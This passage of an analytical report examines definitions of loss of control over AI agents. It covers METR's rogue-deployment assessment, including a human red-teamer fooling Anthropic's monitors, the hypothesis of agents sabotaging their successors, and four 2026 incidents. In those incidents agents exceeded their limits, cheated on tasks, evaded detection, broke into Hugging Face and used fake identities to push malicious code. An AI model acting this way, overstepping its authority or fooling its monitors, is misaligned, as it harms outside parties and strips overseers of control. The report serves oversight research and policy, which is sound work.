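The definition has no threshold for severity, so it covers unauthorised actions as minor as moving a meeting and as serious as permanently deleting a company's records. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, show how much this would include. They gave four models 286 short tasks containing something that might lead the agent to overstep, such as an ambiguous instruction or a misleading message. The agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They overstepped about as often when it did no direct harm as when it did. In one case without direct harm, an agent added a reaction to the user's own code submission.

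If every such action is a loss of control, then people lost control in nearly a fifth of these runs, and the term covers nuisances as well as emergencies. Stix and colleagues would class most of these actions as "deviation", which falls short of loss of control. Zhang and colleagues argue that an overstep damages trust even if it does no other harm. That is a good reason to count oversteps, but a weaker reason to call them all loss of control.

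The definition also needs a complete list of what the operator has authorised in every state. FORGE-Bench has one because its designers wrote the rules and supplied the forbidden tools. A real operator usually writes a few sentences, and someone has to decide whether anything they don't mention is allowed or forbidden. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, although still rarely. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the card also warns that the model may assume it can do anything not explicitly prohibited. In one internal case, a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it removed three others, which few people would have thought to prohibit in advance.

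Even specialists leave gaps in their instructions to agents. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 "unsanctioned" actions by agents in a security test, including the use of fake identities to pressure a stranger, though nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid such methods. AISI's judgement seems right, but it was made afterwards, without checking the actions against a list.

Listing the authorised actions in the prompt can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Qu, Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. GLM-4.6 in Claude Code overstepped in 0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. The gap shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set of tasks that also varied in other ways. Operators should still state the limits, but a test that states them may underestimate how often agents overstep when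 people write casual prompts that leave them out.

An agent that stays within its permissions never meets the first condition, even if it runs forever and nobody knows about it. The forgotten agent on the laptop doesn't meet it, because it had permission to use the forum where it posted 25 near-identical replies. The shop's agent in the earlier example would count only when it took an order after the owner had told it to stop, though the owner had lost the ability to direct it well before then. This definition, like the Institute for Security and Technology's, never applies to an agent whose developer permitted everything.

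Finally, the definition does not account for recovery. One unauthorised change makes the whole run count as a loss of control, whether the operator regains control in three minutes, as Yue did, or never does.

### What a simulation can and cannot establish

The simulation let Ying and colleagues change one factor and hold the rest constant, which nobody could do with a live company's servers. The results support the conclusion that missing limits cause many more violations when a forbidden action is available, but the rates are specific to the set-up. The forbidden tool appeared when it would be most useful, which an agent might have taken as a cue to use it. The experiment also imitated the memory of a long-running agent, but the tasks were short. In the rollback example, the violation came on the third turn.

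The choice of models matters too. OpenAI describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest of the GPT-5.6 family, and Sol, the flagship, did better in a test of whether models avoid damaging users' data. The scaffold may matter even more. Qu, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a scaffold that asks before continuing. FORGE-Bench uses its own simple scaffold.

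Results from one safety test often don't carry over to another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 such tests and found that the realism of the environment affects how safe agents appear. When they tested twelve models on four of them, the rankings showed almost no agreement. The 55% and 62% are therefore poor estimates of how often agents overstep in actual use.

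### Why the definition is still useful

People can apply this definition using a log of what the agent did, a record of what changed and a statement of what the operator allowed. They don't need to estimate costs in dollars, as Stix and colleagues do, or decide whether regaining control would be "extremely costly", as the 2026 international definition requires.

When those records exist, the automatic label is quite reliable. Ying and colleagues had a language model judge every run without seeing the label, and its judgements matched the label in 94.5% of the runs in the first study and in all 600 of the others. In most of the disagreements, the judge counted a run in which the agent had skipped a required check but had not caused an unauthorised change. The judge was another copy of Hy4, one of the models under test, so a human panel would have provided stronger evidence, but the changes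 were rarely ambiguous.

A reliable label lets an operator compare two versions of a scaffold, or check whether a new way of summarising has made violations more common. The definition ignores severity, but that matters little for these comparisons because the operator can record the damage and the time to recovery separately. Zhang and colleagues measure almost the same thing and call it acting "out of authorization". That is probably a better name than "loss of control", because an agent can overstep once and still be easy to correct or stop.

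## Agents running without human knowledge or permission

Yue's agent had no authority to delete emails, but Yue had set it up and wanted it to run. In other cases, nobody has authorised the agent to run at all. Suppose an AI company gives a coding agent 100 hours on a GPU to train a small model, and the agent uses some of those hours to start a second agent that nobody asked for. Under the definition used by Ying and colleagues, the violation occurs when the first agent starts the second. Even if the second agent only solves mathematics problems, it is running without authorisation until somebody stops it.

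An operator can often reverse a forbidden action, for example by restoring emails from a backup, but to stop unauthorised running, someone has to find and end every process. The usual logs may not help, because the second agent may be running outside the scaffold that would have recorded its actions.

### Missing safety measures or missing permission

Researchers call this a rogue deployment. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (Shlegeris, 2024) introduced the term, defining it as any deployment of a model "where the safety measures are absent". The paper was written for Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI models safely even when they might be working against their users. The safety measures are those a company applies to every use of the model, including use by its own staff. One example is having a weaker but trusted model monitor everything the stronger model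 does.

Shlegeris worries about rogue deployments because starting one is much easier than causing a catastrophe. Unless a model is wildly superhuman, it would need a great many actions to gain a dangerous amount of power, and the safety measures would have a chance to catch each one. But an agent with access to the model's weights might need only a very short program to start an unmonitored copy, which could then take those actions with nobody checking them.

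A rogue deployment can be external, on computers the company doesn't control, or internal, in the company's own data centre. The self-copying agents described earlier would be external. Shlegeris suspects that internal deployments are the bigger problem. He argues that a company can prevent theft of the weights fairly simply by limiting how much data leaves the building, but agents that do AI research may need the weights and a lot of computing power for their ordinary work. Internal deployments are easier to end, though, because the company knows where the data centre is and can switch all of it off if it has to.

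METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses a different definition: "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The two definitions classify the central case the same way but differ on several others.

| Case | Redwood Research: safety measures absent | METR: no human knowledge or permission |
|---|---|---|
| An agent secretly starts an unmonitored copy of itself | Rogue | Rogue |
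| An agent starts a copy that nobody asked for, but the usual monitoring covers it | Not rogue | Rogue, at least until somebody notices |
| A thief runs a stolen model | Rogue | Unclear, because the thief knows about it and approves |
| An employee skips the monitoring to save time | Rogue | Not rogue, unless only the company's permission counts |
| A scheduled agent keeps working after its owner has left the company | Not rogue if the monitoring continues | Depends on whether the old permission still counts |

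Redwood Research's definition is better suited to a security team, which needs to find unmonitored models regardless of who started them. But it requires someone to decide when a safety measure is absent. If an agent gets the monitor to approve everything, the monitor is still running but no longer protects anyone, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the deployment has become rogue. METR's definition is closer to this report's subject because it concerns agents that run without a human directing them.

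### Knowledge without permission, and permission without knowledge

METR defines a rogue deployment as agents running without human knowledge or permission. A deployment that people have discovered but not permitted must still count, because METR also assessed whether rogue deployments could survive a determined effort to shut them down, and nobody can make such an effort against something they don't know about. This differs from ordinary English, in which someone who borrows a car "without the owner's knowledge or permission" has neither. Under that reading, a deployment would stop being rogue as soon as somebody at the company noticed it.

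It is less plausible that humans' lack of knowledge would be enough by itself to count as loss of control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Humans read about 50 of them, or at most one in a million.

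Anthropic's managers know these agents exist and have approved their use in general, but no human knows what most of them are doing at a given moment. If an agent were rogue whenever no human knew about it specifically, nearly all of these agents would count as rogue. The forgotten agent on the laptop would be a borderline case of a rogue agent at most, because its operator allowed it to run and never withdrew that permission.

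Permission determines whether an agent should be running, and human knowledge of the agent affects whether anyone can intervene. An agent that has permission but that nobody knows about can still cause trouble, so a company has good reason to look for it, but "unsupervised" would describe it better than "rogue".

Permission is also hard to establish. Agents at technology companies often inherit the access rights of the employee who uses them, as 80,000 Hours explains, so the computer will accept an agent's command to start a new job as if the employee had typed it. Access records then show only that the agent was able to start the job, not that any human agreed to it.

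It would be harder to say whether an agent has human permission if companies let other agents grant it. Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual delegation of AI research to agents "handoff", and they warn that agents may soon make decisions such as whether to deploy a model. In November 2026, when they wrote, humans still made the most consequential of these decisions. Suppose a company authorises one agent to approve the deployment of others, and it approves a thousand. Each has permission under the company's rules, but no human gave it directly. METR's definition specifies human permission, so whether these agents are rogue depends on whether approving the arrangement counts as approving every deployment made under it.

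### METR's assessment of four AI companies

METR published its report in May 2026, after assessing whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started rogue deployments between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one.

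METR's assessment covered whole companies, whereas most earlier assessments covered a single model at its public release. The wider scope matters because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and because the risk depends on the company's security as well as on the model. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

**Means** are the harmful things an agent is able to do. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, and found that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. In one test described by 80,000 Hours, METR collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance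 at identifying which were effective. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, and made nothing in any of four attempts.

**Motive** covers whether an agent might attempt something harmful. The evidence came mostly from cheating. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish or appear to have finished. 80,000 Hours quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one difficult programming task. On another task, Opus was supposed to use a particular older model, but its account was out of credit. It searched online for a free model and used that instead, after noting that the scoring checked only the results.

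These examples suggest that the most likely rogue deployment in early 2026 was an agent short of computing power taking more to finish its assigned task. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. A deployment started to finish a task might well end when the task does. Still, an agent taking computing power for a task would have to get past the same safeguards as one seeking long-term power. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged companies to log such incidents and have the most serious investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what "motives" were behind them.

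**Opportunity** depends on the company's safeguards. METR found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that someone could disable or fool them. It also found that the most advanced models couldn't reason at length without writing it out, so a monitor that reads the reasoning was likely to work. Some barriers don't depend on monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to model weights.

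METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model to test the safeguards directly. The exercise tested whether a capable attacker could avoid the monitors, not whether a current model could. Rein disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic's systems were not monitoring Rein's notes and brainstorming, as they would a model's reasoning, and METR judged that doing so would have exposed Rein almost immediately. METR inferred that avoiding the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. Anthropic has been fixing the weaknesses as people find them.

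Using a human attacker is a reasonable way to test the safeguards because future models may be as capable as that person. But the result is a poor guide to how often current models would succeed, and the exercise covered only one of the four companies.

### What METR concluded

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but "did not have the means to make them highly robust". METR did not report that any agent had done so, and it gave no probability that one would.

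In the minimal deployment 80,000 Hours describes, an agent could take roughly as much computing power as its human user had access to, set up machines to run agents on it, and hide this from a user who wasn't looking closely. Rein's exercise suggested that this much computing power would run only about one copy of a leading model.

The second half of METR's conclusion concerns only the agents' means. They weren't good enough at hiding and planning to set up large, lasting deployments, and METR didn't claim that the companies' safeguards would have stopped a more skilful agent. This is worrying because companies are working hard to make agents better at planning. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months".

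### Robustness is a matter of degree

A rogue deployment that escapes one kind of check may fail another, so whether an agent could get away with it depends on which checks it faces. METR's findings and Rein's estimate, which 80,000 Hours reports, give a rough scale.

| What the deployment has to withstand | Could agents manage this in early 2026? |
|---|---|
| Casual oversight by the person using the agent | Plausibly |
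| Routine checks, such as automated monitors | Perhaps briefly; Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving Claude within days, or weeks at most |
| An active investigation by the company | Not for a deployment of significant scale |
| A high-priority effort to shut it down | No |

Hiding from an investigation and surviving a shutdown are different abilities. A single command might end a well-hidden deployment, while one that everyone knows about could be robust to shutdown if it had copies in enough places. METR's finding about investigations covers only deployments of significant scale, so it doesn't rule out a tiny one having stayed hidden.

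Rein's estimate may seem to conflict with the finding that monitors were easy to fool. The explanation is that a deployment has to avoid detection many times over. As an illustration, suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of giving the deployment away, independently of the others. The chance that it remains hidden after *n* actions is:

P(hidden) = 0.999ⁿ

If a monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of catching each action, an agent's chance of remaining undetected is 90% after 100 actions, 37% after 1,000 and less than 1% after 5,000. A monitor that misses nearly every action can therefore still catch an agent that takes thousands of them.

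The calculation depends on the chances being independent. If an agent discovers a trick that fools the monitor every time, its 5,000th action is no more likely to be caught than its first. A deployment that runs outside the monitoring is also less likely to be caught on any given action, but it still leaves traces in bills, cloud records and network traffic. An investigator could expose it by finding a single inconsistency among these records.

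Even a small deployment could be dangerous if it leads to a larger one. Shlegeris imagines an agent that gets only ten GPUs for an hour and uses them to take thousands of unchecked actions in search of a longer-lasting deployment. Whether this works depends on the agent's ability to plan, an ability that METR found lacking.

Robustness also depends on how closely the defender monitors its systems. The same deployment might last an afternoon at a company that reviews its computing bills every day and a year at one that never does. An assessment of robustness is therefore incomplete unless it describes that monitoring.

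The scale also helps compare definitions of loss of control. Ying and colleagues count starting an unauthorised agent as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, so only a deployment near the bottom of the table could qualify. METR found that companies could still have shut down an unauthorised deployment, so under the report's stricter definition, agents inside the four companies could not yet have caused a loss of control by this route.

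### Undermining control without a rogue deployment

An agent with full permission to run, under all the usual monitoring, might still weaken human control through the work it was asked to do. For example, it could sabotage safety research or tamper with the data used to train its successor. An assessment of rogue deployments doesn't cover this, because every agent involved, even a successor with a hidden flaw, would be running with the company's approval.

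Pistillo and colleagues call one version of this a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent influences the next model's training so that the new model is misaligned too, and sabotages the evaluations that would have revealed the problem. The company then deploys this more capable successor to work on the model after that. Pistillo and colleagues point out that standard evaluations have recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from one Anthropic had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

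One argument is that catastrophes take many actions and so give monitors many chances to catch them. Shlegeris regards sabotage of successors as the most compelling possible exception, because corrupting some training data might take only a few actions, and the later, more capable models would then carry out most of the remaining steps. An agent could do this even if every check for rogue deployments found none.

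The cycle is a hypothesis, and Pistillo and colleagues give no example of an agent completing it. But agents have far more opportunity to try it than they had during METR's assessment. According to Anthropic figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

80,000 Hours points out that AI companies mostly use their own models to monitor their own models, so a monitor might share the faults of the agent it watches. A company can test for this by planting examples of bad behaviour and checking whether the monitor reports them. As of May 2026, companies were not doing such tests on a large scale, because most did not consider collusion between models a current concern.

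### How independent the assessment was

The companies could not veto METR's public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could still influence it. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information, and all of them could redact or anonymise such information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

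METR disclosed all this itself and stands by its conclusions. A reader who commented on the summary argued that the evaluator in such an arrangement "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation", which seems a fair criticism of voluntary assessment. Pressure from companies would presumably push towards reassurance, so the criticism gives little reason to doubt the finding that small rogue deployments were possible. The finding that robust ones were not possible deserves more scrutiny.

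In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the advocacy group Secure AI Now treats the pilot as a model for what Congress should require. It wants regular assessments of whole companies, with final reports that don't need company approval. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also want evaluators to work inside companies, but continuously. They note that Rein's exercise involved one person for three weeks and only some of Anthropic's monitoring systems.

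The chief executives of two of the four companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have since committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive this access. Anthropic says it is doing this because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

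### Evidence since March 2026

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a second Frontier Risk Report, so there is no updated finding on rogue deployments across the four companies. Its other assessments offer some indirect evidence, mostly about Anthropic.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. But on a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered. METR had thought robust deployments were out of reach partly because of this kind of weak judgement. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research had also become harder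 to measure.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's own account of the risk from misaligned models. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

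METR had greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Although METR could state its main conclusions freely, outsiders can check much less of the reasoning behind them.

The finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust is nine months old and depended on weaknesses that METR expected to shrink within months. Over the summer, internal agents at AI companies got out of their test environments and reached outside systems. The finding is good evidence about the agents of early 2026, but a company shouldn't rely on it when deciding how closely to watch its current agents.

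## Four incidents of 2026 judged by the definitions

Four incidents from 2026 show how the definitions of loss of control apply to real events. In one, a private person's agent publicly attacked a software maintainer. In the other three, an AI company or a government institute was testing agents, and the agents acted on outside websites and computers. People had started the agents on purpose in all four incidents, although news reports called the agents in the three tests "rogue".

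### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking the maintainer. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, the maintainer describes the post as an attempt to shame them into accepting the code.

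The attack was public, so the maintainer learned of it quickly, but finding out who was responsible took longer. The maintainer reconstructed the agent's schedule from its activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours after it started.

The maintainer considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It suggests that nobody was typing each step, but it is weaker evidence about who decided on the attack. Somebody could have told the agent at the start to retaliate against anyone who obstructed it, or sent it a single message on the first night. The maintainer leaves open whether the operator directed the attack and thinks the answer matters less than people suppose, because either anyone can now harass a stranger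 with almost no effort or an agent attacked a person without being told to.

The agent's own statements were little help because they gave conflicting accounts of who had instructed it. In a later comment, it wrote that after the attack its operator had told it to work out problems with maintainers and not waste tokens arguing. It also wrote that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance.

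The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The file that defined the agent's character contained lines such as "Don't stand down", and the operator could not say which version of the model had added or changed some of them. The operator guessed that the file had gradually changed after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This explanation is convenient for the operator, and only the file's edit history could confirm it. If it is true, the operator had stopped keeping track of the agent's instructions.

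The operator had authorised the agent to submit code and write a blog, and no known rule barred it from criticising people there. The 59 hours were only part of the time it ran. About a week after the attack, it was still submitting code to other projects and posting on its blog. After the operator came forward, the maintainer asked for the agent's activity on GitHub to stop.

### The test answers on a German wiki

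Between May and July, thousands of agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, to pass each other answers to a test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the full record of edits and described how the test worked. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer that was destroyed when the test ended. It had to look up a number on a public statistics website, wait 10 to 90 minutes, and then answer a variation of the same question, five or six times in all. An agent on its fourth question would write down the questions it had received and its answers, so that another agent still on its second could prepare.

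Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate. They had a web browser for looking things up, and the wiki happened to accept edits from inside the sandbox. It is not publicly known whether their instructions prohibited writing to websites. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, quotes Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who uncovered the activity, as saying, "I doubt they’re supposed to be writing on the open internet." The agents' messages support this inference, because they also included ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions and avoid detection.

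At first, only outside evidence, such as the names the agents chose for themselves, linked them to OpenAI. About a week after the story broke, OpenAI had acknowledged the German wiki but none of the other sites where researchers had found similar messages, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline from the researchers' report. Agents made test edits on a related wiki on May 11 and began posting lists of links on DseWiki on May 24. A moderator noticed on June 2 and cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity rose sharply on June 16, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. On June 19, agents responded to the moderator's deletion of pages in alphabetical order by starting to make backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Activity stopped on June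 22, apart from a final flurry on July 1 and 2.

How long this ran depends on whether one measures the agents' activity or how long their pages lasted. A typical agent was active on the wiki for about two hours and kept no memory afterwards, but its pages stayed up for later agents to read. The moderator could delete any page but could not keep up. De Marzo and colleagues report that when activity stopped on June 22, only 292 of the 4,024 pages had been deleted and not recreated by an agent.

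The published totals also differ. De Marzo and colleagues count 14,591 revisions, or 13,661 after removing three accounts that appeared to be human. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages over six weeks, and Fortune (2026) reports that the activity lasted roughly two months. These figures probably cover different wikis and dates.

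A more important conflict is over when OpenAI knew. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the story broke on September 4. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on June 22, which would mean somebody there knew in June. But the activity could also have stopped because that round of testing had ended, and the flurry in July shows that agents could still reach the wiki. OpenAI has denied that its legal team discouraged an investigation. Outsiders found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents.

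### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident that began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI ran the test on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were allowed to attack the target software, but OpenAI had not given them internet access and meant them to work in isolation from each other.

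Agents had been getting around such limits since the spring. During training, they discovered they could leave notes for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The first note dates from May 12, and by May 26 an agent had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service out, but the leaders who handled this security incident did not know about the notes or how much they mattered. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the notes, and the company resumed testing. By July 8, agents had found new ways to leave messages and to reach the internet.

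*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the next five days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents were often unreliable.

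The agents kept going partly because they were wrong about what counted as finishing a task. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted it and stopped. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the flag. They spent days trying to pass this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

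Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer, but says their attempts to look up solutions online were a main cause of the incident.

Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their limits. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as authorisation, although only OpenAI and Hugging Face could authorise it. Other agents refused to take part, and some argued against particular tactics.

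Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because they count from different starting points. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken over four and a half days, from July 9 to July 13. The agents were inside the company's systems for only about two and a half days, according to its forensic report, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The earlier actions included taking over an application on another company's cloud platform. Fortune (2026) reported in July that most of the 17,600 actions failed. The true total is presumably higher, because the figure covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

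Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had detected and contained an attack by an autonomous AI system but did not know which model was behind it. On July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were the same. This was eleven days after its agents had first broken into an outside system.

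No single decision ended the activity. Hugging Face removed the intruders from its servers. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, but Wijk and colleagues do not know why. From July 13, agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on July 19.

### The UK institute's security test

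The incident at AISI began less than a week later. AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between July 25 and July 28. In the most serious sequence, an agent using Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

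The staff had deliberately given the agents open internet access, mainly to let them download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its scope. But AISI reports that in other runs agents behaved this way even with correct instructions.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

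Two points in the coverage conflict with AISI's account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) gives 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 of them by Mythos 5. AISI counts 17 by Mythos 5 alone, plus two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and its figure is better because AISI examined the runs. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) lists the case among three in which agents evaded containment in their sandboxes. AISI states that no agent tried to break out, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports that none did, because AISI had enabled internet access on purpose.

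### How the four incidents fare under three tests

The definitions described earlier reduce to three tests. The official definitions require that people have lost the ability to direct or stop an agent. Ying and colleagues require that an agent has taken an unauthorised action that changed something. METR defines a rogue deployment as agents running without human knowledge or permission.

| Incident | Lost ability to direct or stop | Unauthorised effect | Running without knowledge or permission |
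|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Probably not; the operator could apparently have stopped it but had lost track of its instructions | Unclear; no limit on what it could publish is known | No; the operator had set it running |
| German wiki | Not shown; the test's operator could presumably end each run, but the wiki's moderator could not | Almost certainly | No; the runs were part of a test, though the operator may not have known about the wiki |
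| Hugging Face | Direction lost for days; ability to stop apparently kept | Yes | No for the agents; yes for the code they ran on Hugging Face's servers |
| AISI | Direction lost in ten runs; AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert | Yes, by AISI's later judgement | No; AISI had started every run |

The first test gives mixed results because a developer may be able to stop an agent that it cannot reliably direct. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days although OpenAI did not want them to, so under the broad reading of the EU Code, OpenAI could not "reliably direct" them. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI had not lost control, because it could end the runs once it knew what was happening. OpenAI has since delayed its largest planned training run, at considerable expense, to prevent another incident, but stopping the agents that were already running cost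 far less.

Of everything in the four incidents, the repairs of early July came closest to a failed attempt at regaining control. OpenAI closed the routes it had found, and within days the agents had found others. However, the security team was dealing with an outage and stolen privileges, and its leaders did not know about the message board. The agents therefore got around a partial repair, and nobody had yet tried to shut them down.

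In all three tests, the agents acted for days or weeks before someone with the power to stop them knew enough to do so. At AISI, about three days of unsanctioned activity came before the alert. Stopping it then took an hour, much less time than in the other two incidents, because the alert went to the organisation that controlled the machines. The wiki moderator who first noticed unwanted edits on June 2 could not end the run, and neither could Hugging Face when it saw an intruder, because only OpenAI had access to the sandboxes and it didn't have their information.

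Whether this kind of ignorance counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition requires that the operator be unable to prevent unwanted outcomes. OpenAI had the technical means to prevent them throughout, but for about ten days, until its own alarm went off, it could have used those means only by accident because it didn't know about the problem. An operator in that position has lost control in practice, even if the off-switch works, so it makes sense to record how long the operator was unaware separately from how long the shutdown took.

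The second test, unauthorised effect, fits the incidents best. It clearly covers the Hugging Face incident, in which agents broke into another company's servers and copied private data. It also covers AISI's incident, because the agent had created fake accounts and sent messages to strangers before the maintainer rejected the malicious code. AISI judged these actions unsanctioned only afterwards.

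MJ Rathbun is the hardest case for that test. The maintainer never agreed to be the subject of the post, but the definition depends only on what the operator authorised. The attack was authorised and the agent was under control if the operator wanted an agent that fought back, but not if the operator wanted only helpful code. The harm to the maintainer would be the same either way. The operator probably had not decided on a limit before the attack.

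None of the four incidents is clearly a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because the operators had started all of these agents and wanted them to run. The closest case is the code that OpenAI's agents ran on Hugging Face's machines without permission. Ending the runs at OpenAI would not have removed that code, and Hugging Face had to remove it and rebuild the affected computers. But the models that chose the actions were running at OpenAI, in runs it had approved.

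Redwood Research's definition leads to a different judgment of the Hugging Face incident because it depends on whether safety measures were absent. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under Redwood's definition, the tests were arguably a rogue deployment from the day they began, even though OpenAI itself had left the monitors off. The same problem arises at AISI, where staff had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

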